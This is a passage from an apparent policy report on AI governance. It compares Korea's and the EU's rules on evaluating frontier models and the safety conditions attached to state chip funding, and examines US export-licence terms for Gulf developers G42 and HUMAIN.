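Korea and the EU are also exceptions among a much wider group than these five cases. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries and the EU, including Brazil, Britain, Canada, Kenya and Singapore but not Saudi Arabia. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They found 101 such documents and recorded each provision in them on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

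Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 6 were binding. Ninety of the 136 mentioned self-assessment, 30 allowed for an independent evaluator, and some offered both. Most named a kind of test but did not define a failing result.

These numbers are a rough guide to how strict the rules are. The researchers counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long guideline adds more to the total than a short law. They also left out defence and national security, because governments often exempt military AI from their general rules and keep the military rules secret. A state-backed developer that trained a model only for the armed forces could fall outside the EU's act.

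The study contradicts itself about Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. But the six binding provisions listed in its findings include two such duties, Article 55 of the EU's act and Article 30 of Korea's.

The Korean statute supports the abstract. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", but calls Article 32 an "obligation". The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the certification as voluntary. Under Article 30, companies that work with high-impact AI should try to get certified, but they don't have to succeed. The mistake may be a translation error, since none of the researchers was proficient in Korean and they used AI for part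 of the translation.

Article 55 is the only binding rule in the study that explicitly requires a developer to test its model. Korea's Article 32 comes close, because assessing the risks of a very large model would be hard without testing it. But it lets a developer rely more on paperwork, and it does not name biological weapons or any other catastrophic risk.

### One model in six countries

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, finds that it is good at breaking into computer systems and wants to publish the weights. The developer's duties under domestic law would depend almost entirely on which country it was in. The training run would use ten times the compute of K2-V2, the largest run among the state-backed models whose training compute can be estimated from disclosed information. On the assumptions used earlier, Korea's planned cluster could complete it in about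 eleven days in FP8.

| Developer's home | Binding duty to assess severe risks | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes: five times the EU threshold, so all of Article 55 applies | Copyright policy, documentation and a summary of training data |
| Korea | No: half the threshold for Article 32 | Notices to users and labels on AI-generated content; more if someone uses the model in a high-impact area |
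| Japan | No | Government guidance; checks on systems sold to the state |
| India | No | Voluntary guidelines |
| UAE | No | Advisory ethics principles; outside reviews for suppliers to banks |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Advisory ethics principles; personal data law |

The French developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks before releasing it. The Korean developer could release it immediately, provided it told users they were dealing with AI. In the other four countries, no AI law would prevent or delay the release.

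But the EU's act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, putting the weights on a public website for download counts as offering the model. An Emirati or Indian developer that released this model worldwide would therefore owe the same duties as Mistral, and would also need to appoint a representative in the EU. EU law would be the only binding law on severe risks that applied to the model, whichever of the six countries the developer came from.

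The Commission's powers over foreign developers may be of limited use. A developer with no European business has little to lose from a European fine, and an order to withdraw the model would come too late once people had copied the weights. A developer could also exclude European users. The Commission has more influence over companies that want to sell in Europe.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far European rules change what companies do elsewhere. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to European customers, because documents are cheap compared with training. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems stronger for dangerous capabilities. If Mistral had to reduce a model's hacking ability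 before releasing it in Paris, it would be unlikely to keep a more dangerous version for customers in Seoul.

### What compute thresholds catch and miss

The big advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. The model can't be tested at that point, but a law can already require its developer to prepare for tests and protect the weights. A regulator can also check the developer's figure against the number of chips it has and how long they ran. A high threshold exempts the thousands of companies that train or adapt small models.

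The main objection to the compute threshold in Korea's Article 32 is that compute is a poor measure of danger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this case in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It wants Korea to drop the threshold and have its safety institute test models already in use, look for failures and publish the results.

The objection has become stronger since then, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below Korea's threshold, although they are far more capable than any model a Korean company has built.

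Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold every year. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would fall below even the European threshold in about fifteen months.

Most state-backed developers publish their weights, so testing models after release, as ITIF proposes, would come too late to keep a dangerous one out of circulation.

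The EU handles this better by combining a threshold, which automatically covers most of the largest models, with a power for the Commission to designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The Commission still has to learn of the danger in time, which is hard if developers do not have to report models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament, for example to lower it as training methods improve.

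Korea's working group is expected to consider whether compute is still the right test for Article 32. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would not affect the three current teams, whose models appear from published figures to have used far less. It would matter for the frontier project, whose planned cluster could reach that level in about two days. But the ministry would also have to define "most advanced technology", or the winner could still claim that the law did not apply to a model a few months behind the best.

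## What governments require in return for public chips

In January 2026 Korea's government removed Naver from its national model project for reusing components that another developer had trained. In August it removed Motif Technologies, a startup whose model had the best benchmark results but did worse in expert and user evaluations. Safety counted for about 2 points out of 100 in the August decision, and officials have not described a minimum safety score that a team must meet to stay in the project. The known conditions on public chips in India, Japan and France mostly concern who the developer is and what it shares.

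### Five kinds of condition

A government can ask for five kinds of thing in return for chips or money:

- national origin, meaning that the developer, its data or the model's trained parameters must come from the country;
- performance, meaning that the model must reach a set level or beat its rivals;
- release, meaning that the developer must publish its model or research, or let other companies use it;
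- reporting, meaning that the developer must account for how it used the support;
- safety, meaning that the developer must test the model for dangers, report incidents or protect the weights against theft.

A grant's release and safety conditions can conflict. A developer that has promised to publish its weights may find during testing that the model is good at breaking into computer systems. Unless the grant makes an exception, the developer has to choose between breaking its promise and releasing a dangerous model.

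### How Korea chose its teams

In August 2025, Korea's science ministry picked five teams for the project, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The teams were to share about 200 billion won of support, including chips and data, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected*. The ministry praised them for planning to build models from scratch and for proposing open-source policies that would let other companies use the models commercially. It also planned to give the chosen companies an official "K-AI" label.

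SK Telecom and Naver Cloud did not need to borrow chips because they had won a separate competition to supply GPUs to the project. The government lent GPUs only to the other three teams, so at first the ministry had less to withhold from SK Telecom than from a startup like Upstage.

The plan was to test the teams about every six months and drop the weakest. 이 reported that by the end, a model should reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months.

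### Why Naver lost its place

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, and said it had disqualified Naver for failing the project's originality test.

The project's rules required each team to start from newly initialised weights, which contain nothing learned from earlier training, and train them itself. Naver's video and audio encoders, the parts of its model that turn images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process, did not meet this requirement. Naver's technical report stated that it had taken the encoders' weights from an existing open model, which open-source licences allowed. Naver had also kept those weights frozen, so its own training did not change them.

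Second vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said that teams could use open-source tools but should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry had already finished its evaluation and did not consider the reply, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), which includes a transcript of the briefing.

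According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the originality test had technical, policy and ethical parts. The policy part covered whether a foreign licence could restrict the model, and the ethical part covered openness about borrowed code and respect for open-source licences. None of the three parts assessed what harm a model could do. Experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical lapse that did not affect whether they passed.

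To check originality, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, the records a developer keeps while it trains a model. Outsiders normally get less access to a private developer's work. A safety reviewer would want some of the same records to check, for example, how much compute a team had used or whether it had trained the model on material about cyberattacks.

### The August 2026 cut

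The project lost both Naver and NC AI, leaving three teams instead of the planned four. Naver chose not to reapply, and Motif won the open place.

For the second round, the ministry again gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for users' opinions, but it changed the benchmarks. In the first round, part of the score depended on a comparison with a target model that each company chose. In the second, 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body.

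Ten outside experts judged each team's strategy, technology, future plans and likely effect on the Korean AI industry. Forty-nine professional users, including people from AI startups, gave up to 15 points, and 185 members of the public gave up to 10. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported the full results:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
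|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). The ministry said Motif's score was the highest of any model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif finished 4 points ahead of LG on benchmarks, but scored 2.4 points lower than LG with the experts and 4.8 points lower with the users.

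The three teams that stayed are also much further from the performance target than the one that left. Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, scored 60 on the same version of the index. Motif reached 78 percent of that score, and the other three reached between 52 and 62 percent. The 95 percent target applies at the end of the project, so the ministry did not break its own rule by keeping them. But it evidently treats borrowed components more strictly than low scores, since it eliminated Naver over a single borrowed component.

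The August cut also weakened the government's influence over Motif, which had just built Korea's most capable model by this measure. According to 안, Ryu said Motif could apply to other government programs but would get no special help. Any safety condition the ministry adds to the later rounds will not apply to Motif.

The ministry still has to choose among the remaining three. Nam said it would pick two finalists at the end of 2026, but in October the ministry expected the third round to run until late January and expected to make the final decision in mid-February 2027.

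### How much safety counted

The August evaluation scored safety as part of the NIA tests. These covered seven areas: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*. The tests carried 15 of the 100 points, so safety was worth about 2.1 points if NIA weighted the areas equally. It was probably worth about the same in January, when the tests carried 10 points and covered five areas.

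Assuming equal weights and no separate pass mark for safety, a team could have scored zero for safety and still gone through. LG finished third, 3.2 points ahead of Motif, and without any safety points it would still have had at least 66.9 to Motif's 65.8. Officials have described a minimum standard for independence, but not one for safety. When a journalist asked in January whether the project had had a disqualification cutoff from the start, Ryu talked about the project's goals and did not name a cutoff.

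The teams' safety scores are not public. SK Telecom had the highest NIA total across the seven areas, 13.4 out of 15, and Motif's works out to 12.7. These totals do not show whether any team did badly on safety, because strong results in other areas could have made up for a low safety score.

The ministry's announcements, as Money Today and The Korea Times reported them, did not describe the safety questions. A short safety test given alongside tests of mathematics and Korean probably checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. Finding out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon takes longer and usually requires specialists. A refusal test is also of limited use for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

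The other benchmarks reward ability, including some abilities that can be dangerous. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index include Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, and a reliability test that checks factual accuracy and whether a model makes things up. None of the nine measures whether a model could help an attacker. A team that made its model better at command-line work would have gained points even if the model had also become better at hacking.

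Lee reported that the expert review rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management. But the published headings for the expert score do not include risk, so it is unclear how many points LG gained from this, or whether the experts meant catastrophic risks or ordinary ones such as wrong answers.

### Who sets the criteria

The ministry agreed the August criteria with the teams it was about to judge. It said it had consulted them several times and none had objected to the final version. Consultation is reasonable because the developers know which tests are out of date and a surprise rule would be unfair. But it also makes a demanding safety test less likely, because every team has a reason to oppose a test it might fail.

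The third round is following the same pattern. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said in October that the ministry was working out the criteria with the companies. He wanted a method that would help the Korean AI industry and produce good models, 안 reported. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had already said that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). His complaint might lead to better safety tests, but the doubts Nam describes were about whether Korean models could compete.

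The ministry released the August scores in stages. On 18 August it named only the three surviving teams. Two days later it gave the top score in each category, after criticism that it was hiding the results of a publicly funded project. It released the full scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The ministry had held back the details to protect the companies. The same reasoning would favour withholding a poor safety result, which would embarrass a company more than a poor mathematics result.

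### What Korea's frontier project asks for

The new frontier project will give its winner about ten times as many chips as each current team has, so its terms matter more. By October, officials had outlined how the state would choose and fund the winning company and how well its model should perform.

None of these terms covers safety testing, incident reporting or the security of model weights, possibly because officials had not yet written the detailed criteria. Nam reported on 5 October that the ministry would outline the criteria later that month. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that neither the selection criteria nor the form of support was clear.

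The project's origins make the lack of any announced safety term more surprising. Bae told parliament that the need for a frontier model came up after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, and that the ministry prepared the project for its budget request in May, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 기업 몰아주기 우려에 사업 구조 변경"* (이, 2026). So the ministry was planning the project before the United States cut off access to Mythos in June. Mythos, which prompted the project, was already known for its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

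Ryu called the 95 percent target vague and wants a more specific one, and the ministry is consulting experts on what it should be. He also described the model as a national security asset. If the new target includes finding flaws in software, the ministry will have to measure a dangerous capability anyway, but a high score might simply show that the developer had met its goal. Under G42's safety framework, a high score on this kind of test leads to stronger safeguards and limits on release.

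Open release would increase the risk from a dangerous model. Ryu said in January that participants in the existing project should contribute their results back as open source, and he mentioned no exception for a model that proved dangerous. The ministry has not said whether the frontier model must also be open. Its comparison with Chinese open models is about performance and does not show whether open release will be required.

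The people who expect to benefit from the budget have done little to press for safety terms. The company heads and academics whom 김 interviewed after the vote wanted the government to buy Korean AI, help small firms and support basic research. Computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul raised privacy, algorithmic transparency and liability for AI errors, but no one in the article asked for tests of dangerous capabilities.

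### India's and Japan's terms

India reserves its subsidised GPU time for Indian users, who apply with a description of their project. The IndiaAI Mission asks more of large-model developers. Its January 2025 call for proposals sought foundation models trained on Indian data, and Sarvam, the first winner, said it would build and run its model in India.

These conditions concern national origin and are looser than Korea's. No published term is known to require Sarvam to test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or secure its weights in return for the 4,096 chips it received. The mission funds safety work through separate research grants on subjects such as bias, explaining a model's decisions and making a model forget part of its training data. Universities can receive these grants, but the developer that receives the chips has no duty to use the results.

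Japan's GENIAC program sets a condition on the developer's origin but allows developers to build on foreign weights. The Tokyo company ABEJA used GENIAC support to adapt Mistral's Mixtral and later one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Naver lost its place in the Korean project for borrowing much less. The Japanese approach spreads the money further, because adapting a model costs far less than training one. However, some of the resulting models have whatever dangerous capabilities the foreign base had, so a safety condition would have to cover those too.

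GENIAC also expects developers to share what they learn, and the economy ministry holds events where they compare methods and mistakes. This helps a small industry improve quickly, and the events could also spread good safety practice. But sharing lessons does not oblige developers to run safety tests, and no known GENIAC term makes support depend on the results of such tests.

### Access to European public machines

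Free access to France's Jean Zay supercomputer depends on publishing the results. This condition applies to research findings, which do not always include the model's weights. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, there in 2022 and published the weights under a licence that bans a list of harmful uses. The access terms left the choice of licence to the researchers, and another group could have chosen one without any limits.

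EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, generally requires applicants to belong to an organisation in the EU or another participating country. Reviewers judge the project's quality, its likely impact and whether the team can use the machine efficiently. The team files a report when it finishes.

The Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition the European Commission launched in 2023, had more specific terms. The four winners shared €1 million and eight million hours of supercomputer time. The organisers wanted new models of at least 30 billion parameters, and expected the winners either to release them under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. Tests for severe risks were not a prominent part of the terms.

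The lack of safety terms in access agreements matters less in Europe than in Korea, because EU law already imposes some of the missing requirements. A team that used public machines to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations would have to meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act regardless of its access agreement.

Mistral is the French developer most likely to build a dangerous model, and it mostly uses its own chips, so the rules for access to public chips hardly affect it. The French state could instead set conditions through Bpifrance, which is a shareholder in Mistral and one of its lenders. Shareholder and loan agreements are normally private, and no safety terms from Bpifrance's agreements with Mistral are public.

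### The owner's terms in the Gulf

A government that owns a company can control it without a grant contract. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both, so he could order HUMAIN to test its models at any time. In Abu Dhabi, G42's chairman is the national security adviser, and the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to a government research council.

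Ownership is publicly known, but the instructions that come with it have not been disclosed. Neither government is known to have published a condition tying chips or capital to safety work. G42's safety framework is the company's own policy. Its chairman may well have approved it to serve the state's interests, but no public evidence shows that G42 would lose money or chips if it ignored the framework.

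The clearest published terms apply to users of the models. When the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, the licence banned certain harmful uses and required separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service. A state institute can therefore attach conditions to a model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can violate the conditions unnoticed.

| Program | Main public conditions | Safety condition |
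|---|---|---|
| Korea's current project | Newly trained weights; a performance target; open-source plans; access for reviewers to reports and training logs | About 2 points in 100; no known pass mark (August 2026) |
| Korea's frontier project | Open competition; private investment; state shares; performance near the best Chinese open models | None announced (October 2026) |
| India's GPU subsidy and model grants | Indian users; Indian data for selected models | None known |
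| Japan's GENIAC | Developers based in Japan; sharing of lessons | None known |
| French and EU public supercomputers | Location of the applicant; publication of results on Jean Zay; final reports at EuroHPC | None known beyond general law |
| Gulf state companies | Owner's instructions not published | None known from the owner |

### Whether a state would be strict with its own champion

A funder can require safety work without waiting for parliament to change the law, and could extend the requirement to models the law doesn't cover. For example, Korea's AI Basic Act would not require a severe-risk assessment of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but a contract could require one for any model trained on public chips. The contract could also require the assessment before release, which is when it matters for open-weight models.

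Korea already has most of the arrangements it would need to test models for dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers read training logs, a public agency runs tests, and the ministry removes teams that break the rules. When critics suggested that some teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, the ministry asked an outside company, Artificial Analysis, to check, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Testing for dangerous capabilities would need different experts, but the relationship between the ministry and the developers would not have to change much.

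The form of the funding affects how long this leverage lasts. The current teams get chips in rounds of about six months, so the ministry can stop supplying them. It would be harder to discipline a frontier company that owned 10,000 chips. Once the state had paid for shares in the company, its influence would depend on the rights attached to those shares, such as a board seat, access to information or a veto over releases. The state could keep more control by paying in stages. The ministry had not settled any of these terms by late October.

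A state has reason to be lenient with a company that it chose, funded and partly owns. If a failed test delays the model, the state loses money as a shareholder and the minister is embarrassed. 서 reported that Bae told parliament the frontier project's failure could seriously affect the national economy. A minister who believes that will find it hard to withhold the finished model over a risk that may never materialise. The frontier project may also have only one recipient. Stopping that recipient would end the project, whereas removing one of four or five teams still left several models in competition.

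Naver's removal is the best evidence against this objection. The ministry disqualified one of the country's best-known technology companies, which was also supplying the project with chips, over a component that most users would never notice. Motif's removal shows that even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee a company's place in the project. Korea can clearly enforce conditions it cares about. But the independence rule served the project's main purpose of building a Korean model, while a safety rule could slow the project down. The Naver case is therefore better evidence of the ministry's ability to enforce a safety condition than of its willingness to do so.

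A government also has selfish reasons to test a model it has paid for. It would share the blame if criminals used the model, and its own security agencies would want to know what the model could do. It would therefore have reason to test thoroughly, but also to be secretive, especially if the agencies wanted to use the model's hacking ability themselves. Outsiders would then have to trust a government that funded, owned, tested and used the model.

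Even strict funding terms bind only the developers that need the support. Naver and Motif are already outside Korea's current project, and support for its two finalists is due to stop at the end of 2027. A company with enough chips of its own could refuse the terms from the start.

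## What chip export licences require of the Gulf states

American law controls exports of AI chips to the Gulf, so the United States can set conditions on the chips that G42 and HUMAIN buy. The known conditions limit who can use the chips and require the companies to guard them. No published condition requires either company to test models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents involving them or hold a model back. G42 has not needed a licence for new chips since July 2026, but that exemption is due to expire on 6 April 2027.

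### How a licence works

An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. The seller normally applies, so for a data centre in Riyadh the applicant might be Nvidia or the company that builds the servers. The application names the buyer and the users and describes what they will do with the chips. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review it.

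The US Commerce Department can refuse a licence application or attach conditions, such as physical guards, protection against hacking, screening of cloud customers and regular reports. It could probably also require tests of models, since export control law serves national security and foreign policy, and a model that can break into power grids affects both.

The US Commerce Department already requires outside testing in one case, the sale of certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) calls for an independent laboratory to test the chips, but not the models that customers train on them. It also calls for customer screening and limits on remote access.

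BIS checks compliance using company records and visits by its officers abroad, including in the UAE. An officer can count chips and compare serial numbers, which is a good way to find out whether someone has moved them to China, but the visit would reveal almost nothing about what a model trained at the site can do.

A company that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Deliberate violations can lead to prison. The US Commerce Department can also revoke a licence or cut a company off from American technology. It has no general way to switch off installed chips, so its main leverage over a Gulf company is control over future purchases. That leverage is considerable because developers need new chips every few years to keep up.

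US law generally keeps export licences and applications confidential, so most of what outsiders know about the Gulf terms comes from official summaries, company statements and the published rules.

### From the Microsoft deal to the diffusion rule

The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to the Gulf in 2023, mainly because US officials feared that China would get the chips or access to them. They were particularly worried about G42 because it had worked with Chinese companies, including Huawei.

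In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an agreement with each other, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

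The text is unpublished, but Microsoft and G42 have said that it covers trade, security, business integrity and "responsible AI". "Responsible AI" is the only known sign that the Gulf's chip terms might deal with how models behave. It could mean tests for dangerous capabilities, or just principles about fairness and privacy. Microsoft would also have a conflict of interest in enforcing the terms, since it owns part of G42 and sells services with it.

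In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) created a pre-approved status for foreign data centres. Operators that passed a review of their security and customers could avoid applying for each shipment.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It exempted most sales to eighteen close allies and capped sales to most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The basic cap was the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions for approved data-centre companies.

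*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarised the bargain as access to chips and models in exchange for accepting "safety and security mitigations". In practice, these mitigations were mostly about security. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes baseline security requirements for approved data centres and new controls on closed (unpublished) model weights.

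The control on weights covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some that foreign companies trained on American chips. This was the closest American chip rules have come to regulating a model made in the Gulf. It governed where the weights could go and how well the holder had to protect them, but it did not require anyone to test the model, and a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights.

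Commerce never enforced the rule. Most of its requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them.

### The 2025 agreements and approvals

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE that week. The American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation that included the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent others from diverting American technology. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. HUMAIN's first deals with Nvidia and AMD also needed American approval.

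Approvals took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department had approved some Nvidia sales to the UAE after the Emiratis made concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. Microsoft waited less time because it already had licences for its own data centres in the UAE. It said licences granted in September 2025 would let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, on top of the equivalent of 21,500 already there.

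In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to receive up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips each. Each allowance equals nearly 90,000 H100s by 8-bit training speed, well above the diffusion rule's basic cap for a whole country. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The reports could cover where the chips are, who the customers are, or both. The department did not mention reports on what models can do.

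### The rules in late 2026

In July 2026 the United States replaced individual licences for many Emirati buyers with a list of approved recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets three groups receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
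- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. The change mostly widens exceptions for approved recipients, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), though press coverage had described it as a general lifting of controls. BIS also intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company.

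A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. They consider American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has complied with export rules. The rule does not mention the applicant's models or its safety framework.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Moving G42's headquarters might be enough, or the U.S. government might want American shareholders in control.

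The security duties that come with the exemption are also unclear. The duties in G42's earlier licences presumably still apply to the chips it bought under those licences, but the July rule lists none for new chips. Morgan Lewis expects the earlier duties to shape what Washington demands of other companies in the region. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42 thinks the new status will make AI more secure.

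Saudi Arabia has no equivalent exemption. The law firm King & Spalding lists it among the countries in the groups that need licences for advanced chips. A second American rule restored the formal licence requirement for those groups on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). HUMAIN's suppliers therefore still need approval, and Commerce can add terms to each approval.

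The November rule also requires a licence if a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Commerce had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally import.

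The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is fewer chips than each Korean team now has. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, so Commerce no longer has to anticipate every use at the time of sale. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

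There is no official public count of the chips that have reached G42 and HUMAIN. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 of the 84 new megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. At 3 kilowatts per chip, the remaining 34 megawatts could support about 11,000 chips, slightly more than Korea plans to buy for its frontier project. HUMAIN could use them for its own models or rent them out.

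War has made the Emirati plans less certain. In September the UAE was reconsidering the design of its Abu Dhabi campus after Iranian attacks on data centres, according to *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, an Arab Gulf States Institute analysis. G42 said that construction was continuing as planned.

### What the known terms guard against

| Term | Main purpose | Public text |
|---|---|---|
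| Approved recipients in the UAE (July 2026) | Keep chips from barred buyers | Yes |
| Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers (November 2026) | Stop barred companies from renting chips | Yes |
| Security duties for G42 and HUMAIN (November 2025) | Prevent theft and diversion | No |
| Reporting duties for G42 and HUMAIN (November 2025) | Let Commerce check compliance | No |
| Removal of Chinese equipment by G42 (2024) | Prevent spying and diversion | No |
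| "Responsible AI" terms between Microsoft and G42 (2024) | Unclear | No |
| General export limits on weapons-related uses | Keep American goods out of weapons programs | Yes |
| Tests of models or reports of AI incidents | Reduce danger from the models themselves | None known |

Some of these terms help with safety indirectly. A data centre secured against theft also protects the model weights stored there, which matters if a model is dangerous and its developer wants to keep it closed. This benefit ends if the developer publishes the weights, as most state-backed developers do.

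The limits on weapons-related uses come closest to addressing dangerous models. They apply even to G42, because being on the approved list does not exempt it. But they depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's purpose. A supplier that knew a buyer planned to use the chips to design a biological weapon could not lawfully ship them without a licence. The limits would probably not apply if the buyer planned to train a general chatbot, even one that might later help someone else design such a weapon.

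The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, warns that advanced models could support cyberattacks and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The rule seeks to keep the chips used to train such models away from Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries. It does not address the case of an Emirati company training the same model and putting it online, which would pose some of the same dangers.

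### Emirati developers and American tenants

Suppose G42 and OpenAI each train a model in the same building in Abu Dhabi, and both models are very good at finding software flaws. American export rules let both companies receive the chips without a licence, but their positions differ after that.

OpenAI remains an American company wherever it trains. Two American state laws require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed the White House Accord. The US government could restrict foreign access to OpenAI's model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. If OpenAI moved the weights to another country, American officials could still question the company and, if necessary, penalise it.

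G42 would have to follow its own safety framework only because it chose to adopt one. No known American term would require it to show the Commerce Department its test results or delay a release. The diffusion rule might have controlled the weights of a large enough closed model, but the November rule formally removed that control. To restrict the model itself, the US government would probably need a new rule. It could still threaten to withhold G42's next chips, which might work even without a written term.

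Other Emirati developers have more trouble getting chips, but their models face no more scrutiny. The July list does not name MBZUAI or the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that depend on government grants, so it is unclear whether TII, which belongs to a government research council, qualifies. Either institute could probably rent computing power from Core42 without American approval, because the new limits on renting apply only to customers from China and other embargoed countries.

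HUMAIN, a Saudi developer, is in a similar position, except that its suppliers need export licences. Each new application gives the US Commerce Department a chance to ask about HUMAIN's models, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

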